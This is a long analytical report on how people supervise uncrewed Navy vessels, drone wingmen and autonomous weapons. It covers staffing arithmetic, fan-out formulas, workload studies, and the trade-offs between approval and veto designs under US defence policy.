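The next round of tests does not require high speed or refuelling at sea. Christopher Miller, who took over uncrewed systems after Gassler's removal, said he was relaxing the rules to keep more companies in the competition. More companies should mean lower prices, but vessels that can't refuel at sea will have to return to port more often, and people there will have to service them.

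Published figures for the size of the MUSV fleet differ because they count different things. In August, *All About the Navy's MUSV* (Collins, 2026) reported a plan to acquire 36 vessels in fiscal 2026 and more from 2027 to 2031. The firm order, placed in September, a day before that fiscal year ended, was for 30. Ceder also mentions a goal of going from four vessels to 30 by 2030, but only in the Indo-Pacific. Thirty new vessels and the four existing ones would make 34, so the Navy presumably expects to send some elsewhere or retire the older ones. The first of the new vessels are due by the end of September 2027.

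### Who watches a ship with nobody on board

On 14 October 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that a large crewless vessel had deployed with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts, which he called a first for a carrier group. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that the Navy did not name the vessel or disclose its payload. In The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a person familiar with the ship identified it as Seahawk. Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it, and Cao's remark "Imagine having more guns out there" doesn't establish that it now carries weapons.

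Personnel from the Roosevelt had already operated Seahawk during a large exercise near Hawaii earlier in the year. If the same arrangement continues on the deployment, the work of watching the vessel would move to the carrier, whose crew would have to supply the people. GAO found that carriers of the Roosevelt's class had far fewer enlisted sailors than they needed.

The Navy can also supervise vessels from ashore. In 2022 it set up a unit in San Diego to operate its first crewless ships, and in the MUSV trials the single order came from a command and control station. Operators ashore can watch vessels in several places and are less exposed to attack at sea, but they depend on long-distance links. A crew on a nearby ship can use shorter-range radio and send help. But if an enemy sinks that ship, someone else must be ready to take over supervision of its crewless vessels.

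A watch post ashore may need more people than the same post at sea. There are 168 hours in a week, so filling one post continuously takes at least 2.4 sailors working 70 hours each at sea, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each ashore. With leave and illness, the shore post needs about five. The extra people might be worth it, since a well-rested supervisor is more likely to notice a problem.

The Navy is still working out how to use the new vessels. A special centre will develop tactics and training for them, according to ExecutiveGov. These will have to cover machinery failures. The vessel can switch to a spare system or continue at reduced speed, and its supervisor can order it home if the link still works. If it stops completely, another ship has to tow it or send people aboard. A ship 300 miles away would take 12 hours to arrive at 25 knots. Until then, the drifting vessel is a danger to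 others, and smaller drone boats have already had accidents in tests.

Distance makes all of this harder in the Pacific. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, said drones had done well in Ukraine but challenged people to "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of ocean. An MUSV that met the Navy's original requirement would need to refuel at least once over that distance. In September the destroyer USS Chafee practised refuelling the crewless Seahawk from the destroyer's stern. This requires some of the destroyer's sailors, though none aboard Seahawk.

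A crewless ship has nobody aboard to resist a boarding party. Cameras may show the supervisor what is happening, and software could lock the controls or erase secret data, but only another ship or aircraft can make the boarders leave. In August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing a small US Navy sailing drone in the Persian Gulf, and released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived.

Boarding a crewless vessel is also less risky for the boarders because nobody aboard can shoot at them, which could make such seizures more common. But the boarders can't take hostages, and a government may react more calmly to losing a machine than to having its sailors captured.

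Keeping people out of danger is still the best argument for these vessels. If the Fitzgerald had been crewless, none of its sailors could have died, although the container ship's crew would have been at risk. Cao said that underwater drones had cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz without exposing minesweepers and their crews to Iranian attack. For a job like that, accepting less on-the-spot oversight may be reasonable.

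### The people who are not on board

An aircraft with no one on board can still need many people to operate it, as the Air Force's remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper shows. A pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras, run each flight from the ground. Keeping those two seats filled day and night takes about ten people, by the same calculation as for a shore watch post. Other crews have usually handled take-off and landing from near the runway. Mechanics maintain the aircraft that take turns on patrol, and analysts watch the video. An often-quoted Air Force figure from around 2011 for the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, was about 170 people for one round-the-clock patrol. That figure is old and for a different aircraft, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

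The Air Force's forecast that its CCA unit at Beale will need about a tenth as many people does not mean that a CCA patrol needs 17 people instead of 170, because the Predator figure describes aircraft that are flying all the time, while the Beale jets will mostly wait on the ground. If each flight lasted four hours, people would have to prepare six flights a day to keep one CCA in the air around the clock, and a fighter or some other control post would have to be available throughout.

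A CCA does need fewer operators than a Reaper. A Reaper needs its own pilot and sensor operator, while a CCA shares a pilot with a fighter. This works only if the pilot doesn't have to watch the CCA closely. In *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich said pilots at first wanted all the information and control over every detail. As they grew more comfortable, they decided they did not need to see some of the information. That frees them to fly their own aircraft, but it also means some of the reduction in crew comes from less human oversight.

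The number of people needed to run crewless ships depends heavily on maintenance. Suppose, for illustration, that the Navy operates 30 crewless vessels and gives each of them five people to fill a watch post and ten to maintain it. That makes 450 people, compared with 1,200 at sea, and more ashore, for 30 ships with crews of 40. If one post could watch five vessels, the number of watchers would fall from 150 to 30, but the total would fall only to 330. At that point, making the vessels need fewer repairs would reduce the total more than having each post watch more of them.

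This comparison also assumes that the crewless ships replace crewed ones, but so far the Navy seems to want them as additions. Admiral Lisa Franchetti, Caudle's predecessor, told the Senate in 2023 that the latest assessment called for 381 crewed ships as well as crewless ones. If the 30 vessels in the example were additions, they would require 450 more people, not 750 fewer. The Navy was already nearly 25,000 enlisted sailors short of its target in January 2024.

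## How many machines one person can supervise

Crewless ships need fewer people if one watch post can cover several, and the Air Force has planned on two CCAs for each fighter. Both ideas depend on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors the machines and steps in when necessary, while the machines work out the details. Flying a drone by remote control takes nearly all of one person's attention, but supervising it should take less, which may leave enough for a second drone.

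Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct without performance falling. The usual arrangement has been at least one person per machine. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, reports that US civil rules don't let anyone fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, and that in 2019 DARPA gave at least one operator per vehicle as the norm for military drones too. DARPA's CODE programme tried having one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, sometimes without communications or GPS.

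### The fan-out formula

The standard formula, from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, uses two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably while its supervisor ignores it. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to get it working acceptably again, including time spent thinking.

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

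Suppose an uncrewed wingman works well for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. After helping one wingman, the supervisor has 60 seconds before it needs help again. That is enough time to help four others, so one person can supervise five wingmen.

This assumes that the supervisor turns to each wingman as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) pointed out that machines often have to wait, so they added waiting time to interaction time. Their study, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, was partly funded by the Office of Naval Research.

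Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each wingman waits 15 seconds, the number one person can supervise drops from five to three. A fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly. If flying takes half of the pilot's attention, 15 seconds of supervision takes 30 seconds, and the number drops to about two.

| Supervisor | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
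|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing else and responds at once | 60 s | 15 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Does nothing else but responds late | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| Is also flying a fighter | 60 s | 30 s | 15 s | 2.3 |

The waits would probably get longer too, since a pilot dodging a missile won't be watching the wingmen. With 30 seconds of waiting, the last answer is exactly two. The Air Force also assumes two in its planning, but the match is a coincidence because the times in this example are invented.

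The Air Force has not published its own figure for how many CCAs one fighter can control. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, its director of force design, said that one fighter could control more CCAs than the service had thought, and with less sophisticated autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reported that the exact number was classified. Kunkel based his statement on tests and simulations, so outsiders can't tell how much else the pilots had to do during them.

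### What the formula leaves out

Cummings and Mitchell present their version as an upper limit, not a prediction. In the first example, five wingmen each need 15 seconds out of every 75, so the supervisor is busy all the time. But earlier studies found that people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Three wingmen would keep this supervisor busy 60% of the time and four would do so 80% of the time, so even four is probably too many.

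Several machines can also need help at once. If five wingmen each need help a fifth of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at the same time about a quarter of the time. In combat, one burst of jamming or one enemy attack can affect every wingman, so the moments are not random. If all five need help together, the last one waits a minute.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a similar warning about robots that learn manual tasks. It estimates that ten robots sharing one operator would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of the operator's time, depending on the task. These averages don't limit how many robots could need help at once or how long they might wait. The paper suggests pausing any robot that is waiting, which is easy for a robot at a workbench, but a jet would have to keep flying, for example by circling.

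Interaction time tends to grow as the supervisor takes on more machines. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: deciding which machine needs help, remembering what that machine was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two should take longer with more machines. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of the total. A cockpit touchscreen that only makes commands easier to give may therefore raise fan-out less than its designers hope.

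Neglect time depends on the surroundings and the supervisor as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting simulated robots run until they reached their goal or got stuck. The results were consistently too high because real users stepped in earlier, either because they saw a dead end coming or because they didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle.

The same wingman will also need more help in a fight than on a quiet patrol. In the example of the busy pilot, if the wingman's neglect time fell from 60 seconds to 20, the fan-out would fall from 2.3 to 1.4. The pilot could then manage two wingmen on the way to the battle but only one after it started, a drop that a peacetime test could easily miss.

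### From two robots to a hundred

Experiments have produced very different numbers, largely because their tasks varied so much. In *Plan or not* (2014), people guided a robot through a search-and-rescue task while solving puzzles, and the fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate at once) was only about two. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated searches, performance levelled off at about eight robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to 12.

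Researchers still use the formula to plan such experiments. *FleetScape* (2026) used a version of it to decide how many inspection drones to give each participant. In trial runs, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Sending it off after charging took about five seconds, taking manual control took 38, and replanning its route took 51. Those figures imply a fleet of roughly nine to 12 drones if the participant has no other tasks.

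Cummings and Mitchell drew on an earlier experiment by Cummings and Guerlain that is closer to military work. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised eight, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. The missiles were highly autonomous, so nobody had to steer them. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and knew less about the situation, which suggests a limit between 12 and 16 for that task. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of ten or 11.

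In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. The drones followed a planned route, and the supervisor had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

The researchers timed how long drones waited while the supervisor worked on their problem, while they queued behind another drone, and while the supervisor had not noticed that anything was wrong. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including all the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But unnoticed problems made up a similar share of the waiting with all four displays, which makes that finding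 more convincing. The finding suggests that helping supervisors notice problems would reduce waiting more than helping them fix problems faster.

The largest number comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that aimed to let one person deploy up to 250 air and ground robots across ten city blocks. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's "swarm commander" during the final field exercise at a US Army training site. The commander's workload, estimated continuously from physiological sensor data, often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

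In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams said the team deployed more than 100 vehicles at once and collected data over about ten days. Overload typically lasted three to five minutes and came at stressful moments, such as on a day when the wind reached 29 miles an hour. When Adams asked afterwards, the commander reported never having felt unable to continue.

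This is strong evidence that one person can run a mission with 100 robots, but weak evidence that one person can keep track of each of them. Looking at every robot for five seconds would take the commander more than eight minutes. The commander instead gave orders to groups and relied on the robots to handle most problems themselves. Adams also helped design the system, and the commander had no aircraft to fly.

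The commander still needed other people to keep the drones flying. An off-the-shelf drone's battery lasts about 20 minutes, so keeping one drone in the air for three hours would take eight battery changes. The software could send a replacement drone when a battery ran low, but somebody on the ground had to change the battery.

### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

In 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jets during combat training in Florida, according to *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025). The flights showed that controlling two uncrewed jets from one fighter is technically possible, but the announcement gives no measurements of the pilots' workload, so the better evidence comes from simulators.

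Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested whether pilots knew where their drones were. Five military helicopter pilots in a Munich simulator gave tasks to as many as seven drones. From time to time they were told to look at a particular drone on the map, and cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it. The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 seconds with three. With up to seven drones, the median stayed about the same, but the times varied more.

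The researchers had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, but concluded that the real limit was much lower. Their data are only weak evidence for this, because the differences were not statistically significant and there were only 59 eye movements in total. The pilots also didn't have to fly the helicopter, so they probably did better in the test than they would while flying.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), a study by the training company CAE, used a more realistic task. Its 28 participants, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed wingmen from a tablet. On each of four missions, they had to sort five radar signals into real targets and decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each signal, based on the wingmen's sensors. The researchers sometimes made these scores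 misleading.

Participants identified fewer signals correctly when the scores were bad, and their average trust fell from 3.8 to 2.4 out of five. The first few scores affected trust most, and it changed little if the scores improved or worsened later in the mission. The researchers also had fishing boats turn hostile to raise the workload, but higher reported workload was clearly associated with worse performance on only one mission. They thought the boats might not have been demanding enough. Since everyone had four wingmen, the study can't show whether two would have been easier.

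In a French study, *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 young military aircrew flew a simulated fighter at low altitude for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, the cockpit showed a picture with a target proposed by a drone and a statement about the target's position relative to another object. They had up to ten seconds to decide whether the statement was correct.

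On the first flight, the two groups in the study got 48% and 51% of their answers wrong. Half of the statements were wrong, so they did no better than chance. They took between seven and eight seconds to answer. If each drone needed eight seconds of attention every 90 seconds, the fan-out formula would give about 11 drones. A fan-out based only on response time can therefore be badly misleading, because it counts a wrong answer as a completed task.

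A few measurements now come from real exercises. During Valiant Shield in 2026, researchers used wrist sensors to record the workload of F-35 pilots in Japan who were training with computer-generated wingmen. U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026) describes the exercise as the first live one to use virtual CCAs, but gives no results for the pilots. Anthony Nguyen, who ran that part of the research, said that being able to do it was "a win."

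None of these studies compared different numbers of wingmen while the pilots were also flying. That comparison would be the most useful for deciding how many CCAs to assign to each fighter, and the Air Force may have made it in classified tests.

### More autonomy, less awareness

Making a machine more autonomous usually lengthens its neglect time, which raises the fan-out. In *Plan or not*, the fan-out was 1.66 when the robot could not plan (one robot took up about 60% of a person's time) and 2.30 when it could (about 43%).

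The formula gives unrealistically high numbers for very autonomous machines. In the Navy's tests, a ship ran for 26 hours on one order. If such a ship then needed five minutes of attention, the formula implies that one person could supervise 313 of them. But that person would know almost nothing about a ship until it signalled for help, and would then need much more than five minutes to find out where it was, what it had been doing and what was around it.

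Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes it to operators who are not engaged in the task, don't know how it is going, and don't trust the system or each other. "Out of the loop" here refers to the supervisor's attention, not the category of weapon, so it can describe even someone who is "on the loop" in the Pentagon's sense and has a working stop button.

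Cummings and Mitchell's most automated display armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds. This removed a lot of work, but supervisors still failed to notice other problems, and the predicted fan-out was 36% lower once the waits were included. Cummings and Mitchell warned that a supervisor in an unfamiliar situation may not understand enough to tell whether the automation is working properly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse.

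Pilots who ask for less data about the CCAs as they grow more confident may add to the problem. According to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, much of that confidence came from virtual trials. If the software behaves differently in combat, the pilots will lack some of the data that could have shown them the change.

A supervisor with too little to do can also lose awareness. Bored people let their attention drift, and people who have seen a machine work well for hours stop expecting it to fail. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) notes that tasks that are too easy can lead to errors and slower reactions, much as overload does. Underload and overload need opposite solutions, so a design that only reduces workload can go too far.

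Suppose a crewless ship needs attention once every 26 hours and its supervisor works eight-hour watches. The supervisor would have nothing to do on about two watches out of three. With ten ships, there would be about three requests per watch, which is still easy work but would probably make it easier to stay alert. A supervisor of ten quiet ships might therefore notice trouble sooner than a supervisor of one, but could be overwhelmed if a storm or an enemy fleet caused problems for all ten at once.

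### Plays, alerts and adaptive displays

Preset plays, like those in the Air Force's IMPACT system, have the best field evidence. If an operator commands each robot separately, the work grows in proportion to the number of robots. At 15 seconds each, 20 robots would take five minutes, while one play for the whole group might take 30 seconds to adjust and send.

OFFSET's commander used such plays. Adams told Oregon State University that workload rose while the commander adjusted a play and dropped significantly after the commander sent it. Launching the main mission plan caused no real change, because the team had prepared it in advance. But one badly chosen play sends the whole group to the wrong place.

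Operators may need a way to correct one robot without redirecting the rest. One research team found that people performed better when they could both set the group's goal and control individual robots. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* describes the team's later version of these controls for two operators and a test of it on 14 pairs, each with eight robots.

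An alert about a future problem can distract a supervisor from a present one. One of the displays in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested changes to the schedule. It was meant to help people avoid overload, but they became preoccupied with perfecting the schedule and stopped noticing what the drones were doing. In the busier session, their drones queued for significantly longer than with the most automated display. The suggestions also sometimes fixed one conflict by creating another.

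A short training course produced a large improvement in the French study. Eighteen of the airmen spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 target statements, with feedback after each one. When they flew again the next day, they still got 25% wrong, but this was down from 48%, and they answered about 1.6 seconds faster. The 22 airmen without training improved only from 51% to 43%. Reported workload fell by a similar amount in both groups, so asking pilots how hard they were working would not have shown which of them had become better at the job.

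Workload-adaptive displays would show less information, or hand more work to software, when the supervisor is overloaded. This requires measuring workload as it changes. Hamann and colleagues tried eight kinds of measurement on 14 airline pilots during an hour in a simulator. Measures of brain activity and heart rate could distinguish between levels of difficulty, but some measures worked better when workload was low and others when it was high. The researchers wrote that no combination of sensors in earlier studies had clearly outperformed the rest or measured workload precisely.

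An adaptive display with poor measurements could do harm, for example by mistaking a pilot's fear for overload and removing information just when the pilot needed it. For now, the sensors are probably more useful after the flight. At Valiant Shield, researchers compared battle managers' workload with a recording of events and could see which jobs a commander should divide among more people.

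## Approving an attack, stopping an attack, and the time available for each

If an uncrewed jet needs a new route while its supervisor is busy, it can circle until someone is free. A weapon that has found a target may not be able to wait, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does if nobody responds. In an approval design (a human in the loop), the weapon holds its fire until a person agrees, while in a veto design (a human on the loop), it fires unless a person stops it.

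### The same steps with different defaults

| Step | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors find an object | Sensors find an object |
| Identify | Software suggests what it is, and the operator checks | Software decides what it is, and the operator may check |
| Decide | The operator approves or refuses | Software decides, and the operator can object |
| Fire | The weapon fires after approval | The weapon fires unless the operator has stopped it |
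| Assess | The operator can look at the result before approving another shot | The weapon may fire again while the operator is still looking |
| If the person does nothing | No shot | A shot |

US air defences of the late 1950s relied on people to approve attacks. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, a system called SAGE combined reports from many radars and showed operators which defences could reach each target, and the operators then gave the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists newer systems that can fire without a person triggering each shot, including the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missiles. Aegis and Patriot have several modes with different amounts of autonomy, so the same weapon may need a person's approval to fire in one mode but fire unless a person vetoes it in another.

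The assessment step limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, used the term "damage potential" for the harm a faulty machine can do before someone corrects it. If a weapon fires every five seconds and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the weapon will have fired four times at the wrong targets. If each shot needs approval, an operator who sees the first mistake can refuse the second shot. A jet with two missiles can make only two such mistakes, but identical jets share their software faults, so 100 of them could make 200.

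The Air Force has promised that a human will approve attacks by the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* described the F-22 pilot who directed a drone in 2025 as "on-the-loop", but the term referred to mission commands and does not indicate who would release a weapon.

### A missile 25 kilometres away

Suppose a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile at 25 kilometres. The missile flies at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, so it arrives in about 37 seconds. If the ship's defences need 10 of those seconds to track the missile, aim and hit it, the operator has 27 seconds to approve the shot. An operator who takes 15 seconds to decide has 12 to spare. If two missiles arrive together and the operator considers them one after the other, the decisions take 30 seconds, and the second approval comes three seconds too late.

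A radar that detected the missile at 50 kilometres would leave the operator about 64 seconds, enough for four decisions instead of one. A missile flying twice as fast would cover the original 25 kilometres in 18 seconds and leave the operator only eight seconds, too short for even one decision.

Designers can keep the approval step by shortening each decision. At five seconds each, the operator could approve five shots within 27 seconds, but would have less time to notice if one of the objects was a friendly aircraft. The operator could also approve the whole group at once, which is quick, but the group might include something that shouldn't be attacked. More operators could share the work, though an enemy can probably add missiles faster than a ship can add trained people.

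An operator has no more time to check targets with a veto than with approval. Suppose the radar shows four objects and the operator can examine only one properly. If the operator must approve each attack, the defences fire at one object at most, and the other three get through. With a veto, the defences fire at all four unless the operator objects. If one of the four is a friendly aircraft, there is a one in four chance that the operator is examining it, and even then the defences may fire before the operator finishes. A captain facing four missiles would still probably choose the veto, because the alternative is to let three hit the ship.

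Scharre compared this problem with chess, where people and computers playing as a team could beat computers playing alone. But in fast games, with 30 to 60 seconds a move, the person added nothing and sometimes introduced errors. The comparison is loose, because a chess program has the position of every piece while radar data is incomplete, but it suggests that a person with a few seconds per target may contribute very little.

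Operators can sometimes approve targets even when a system must fire quickly. The C-RAM system defends US bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and an operator approves each target. Its software tracks the incoming round and marks off the sky around friendly aircraft so that the gun won't fire there. The operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way, then presses a button. There is time for this because the software has reduced the decision to two simple checks.

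The argument from speed is also much weaker for attack than for defence. A pilot sending a CCA against a radar station can usually take another minute, and waiting too long may only mean a second trip. Air combat falls between the two. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 600 metres a second cover 60 kilometres in 100 seconds, which is enough time for six 15-second decisions if the pilot has nothing else to do.

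### Wrongful shots and missed targets

The two designs turn the machine's errors into wrongful shots in different ways:

Wrongful shots with approval = machine errors × chance that the operator approves an error

Wrongful shots with a veto = machine errors × chance that the operator fails to stop an error in time

In an invented example, the software picks 1,000 targets, of which 950 are real and 50 are mistakes. An operator with time to check a target recognises 80% of the mistakes and never rejects a real target. The example assumes that people check equally well in both designs.

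| What the operator does | Wrongful shots, approval | Wrongful shots, veto | Real targets missed, approval | Real targets missed, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every target in time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks half the targets in time | 5 | 30 | 475 | 0 |
| Accepts everything without checking | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When the operator can check only half the targets, 25 of the mistaken ones go unchecked. If the operator must approve each attack, the weapon doesn't fire at those 25, but it does fire at five others that the operator wrongly approves. If the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, it fires at all 30. The difference comes entirely from unchecked targets, so it disappears when the operator has time to check every target.

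In this example, requiring approval prevents 25 wrongful shots but lets 475 real targets escape, or 19 for each wrongful shot prevented. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the targets are and what would be hit by mistake. It is a bad trade-off if the targets are missiles about to hit a ship, but a good one if they are supply lorries that will be on the same road tomorrow and the mistakes would be buses. The Department of Defense accepts that there is a balance to strike, stating in its directive that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

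The designs also give the same result when the operator stops checking and approves by reflex. A person still presses a button for each attack, but every machine error becomes a wrongful shot. Automation bias and a long run of correct suggestions both make reflexive approval more likely.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested approval with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent them instructions, some of which conflicted with the pilots' goals or led the flight computer to do something inappropriate. The pilots often missed these problems, especially when short of time, and let the computer go ahead. They were worst at noticing when the computer carried out an instruction incorrectly. A CCA pilot could make a similar mistake by checking that the target is an enemy ship but not where the software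 will fire from. The experiment didn't involve weapons, but the participants were professionals using approval in a familiar kind of aircraft, so it is fairly good evidence that approval alone is not enough.

A veto has its own difficulty, which Dekker and Woods studied in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They looked at plans for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Controllers who step in early have little evidence that anything is wrong, but if they wait for better evidence, they may have no time left to act. The supervisor of a weapon has the same problem, and the weapon fires if the supervisor hesitates. Cummings and Mitchell's volunteers had 30 seconds to object before the simulated drones fired, which is more than the total time available in the ship example.

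### When an armed aircraft loses its link

An unarmed drone that loses contact with its operators needs only a rule about where to fly. The Air Force's Global Hawk, for example, lands itself at an emergency airfield, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An armed aircraft also needs a rule about its weapons. If a supervisor must approve each attack, losing the link prevents new attacks. Under a veto design, an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, so a jammed radio produces the same silence as a supervisor who is content to let the attack proceed. Such a design therefore needs an extra safeguard, such as a regular signal from the supervisor without which the weapon cannot fire. This would restore control, but it would also let an enemy disarm the aircraft by jamming the signal.

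The 2023 directive limits attacks after a lost link through its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, not through a separate rule. A CCA used as one could finish an attack on a ship the pilot had already chosen, but it couldn't choose another ship. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, the directive also requires it to end the attack or get more input from an operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it has to end the attack.

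An attack that a person has approved can still be a mistake. Scharre quotes an account of two F-15E fighters sent against a mobile radar in Serbia in April 1999. One crew launched a weapon at the coordinates they had received and watched through the camera in its nose. At 12 seconds from impact the picture became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. At three seconds the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew had already approved the attack, and their ability to stop it protected the church. A weapon that attacks only with a person's approval should therefore also have a way to call off the attack, if the technology allows it.

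Many drones in Ukraine avoid part of the problem because they strike soon after the human decision. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that AI takes control for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers that in about 17 seconds. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could still adjust their path if they lost the signal. In both cases, a person chose the target, and the target had little time to change before impact.

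### Permission given in advance

A commander could also approve an attack before the link fails. The aircraft would take off with permission to attack certain targets within a set area and period. The weapon remains semi-autonomous if that permission covers one radar station at a known position, but is autonomous if it covers any radar within a 20-kilometre square.

According to Heller (2023), Russia's Lancet drone can attack without further human input once it has an area and a preselected target. Heller says it is unclear whether anyone has used Lancets fully autonomously, since a person normally supervises their missions.

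One can reasonably argue that the wider permission is still a human decision. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College, says the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and define human judgment across the whole process of an attack. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, also argues that human control works best when it covers the whole targeting process. A commander who studies an area for a day, checks what else is there and sets tight limits may exercise more judgment than an operator who has three seconds to press a button.

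But the commander's judgment applies to the situation at the time of the decision. If the tanks scatter before the swarm of drones arrives, the chain of human judgment has arguably broken, according to Just Security. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

How much can change depends on the size of the area, the length of the permission and the amount of traffic. Suppose civilian ships with a radar like the enemy's enter an area about once every ten hours. There is roughly an 18% chance that at least one will enter during a two-hour permission, and about seven would enter during a three-day one. In granting the two-hour permission, the commander could weigh the risk and make a considered decision about a known situation. Granting three days means accepting in advance that the software will have to sort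 enemy ships from civilian ones, with nobody to check its choices.

The directive requires some limits of this kind. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reads the directive as forbidding weapons with no bounds on time and geography, but the directive sets no maximum for either. It also does not require a person to approve each attack, although a Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that an operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive.

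### The case for supervised autonomy

Supporters of a veto favour it partly because it takes less time than approval, and for a ship under attack by several missiles they are probably right. The time budget above leaves no good alternative to a veto unless the ship gets earlier warning or one approval can safely cover all the missiles.

The other practical argument concerns jamming. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, since most become useless when an enemy cuts it. It favours moving people away from the fighting, first to remote-control stations and eventually onto the loop, where they supervise. But a supervisor also needs a link, so jamming is an argument for full autonomy rather than supervision. Replacing approval with a veto helps only when the link can carry an occasional order to stop but is too slow or unreliable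 for constant approvals.

CSIS also says that Russia is learning from fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. But elsewhere in the same paper it says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. The United States does face competitive pressure, but on that evidence it is not yet far behind.

People make serious mistakes too. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to CNA. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. During the major fighting in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties. These figures don't show that software would have done better, and they don't include the attacks that people rightly refused to make. Software that warned the troops about the sickles would have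 used the machine's strengths while leaving the decision to people.

There is also a moral argument for letting weapons fire without approval to protect crews. If sailors will die unless a gun fires in the next ten seconds, it is hard to justify making it wait for someone to press a button. But this argument applies only to defending people. CSIS points out that after Iran shot down an F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft. Avoiding such rescues is a good reason to send an uncrewed jet instead, but it does not justify letting that jet attack without approval.

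A delay in defending a crewless ship risks the ship and its cargo but no sailors on board. Yet the directive's exemption from senior review is broader for these ships. Scharre noticed that it covers weapons defending a crewed ship only against time-critical or saturation attacks, but has no such limit for weapons defending a crewless one. Some crewless ships may carry missiles that a fleet needs for its own protection, which could justify firing early, but the exemption isn't limited to those ships.

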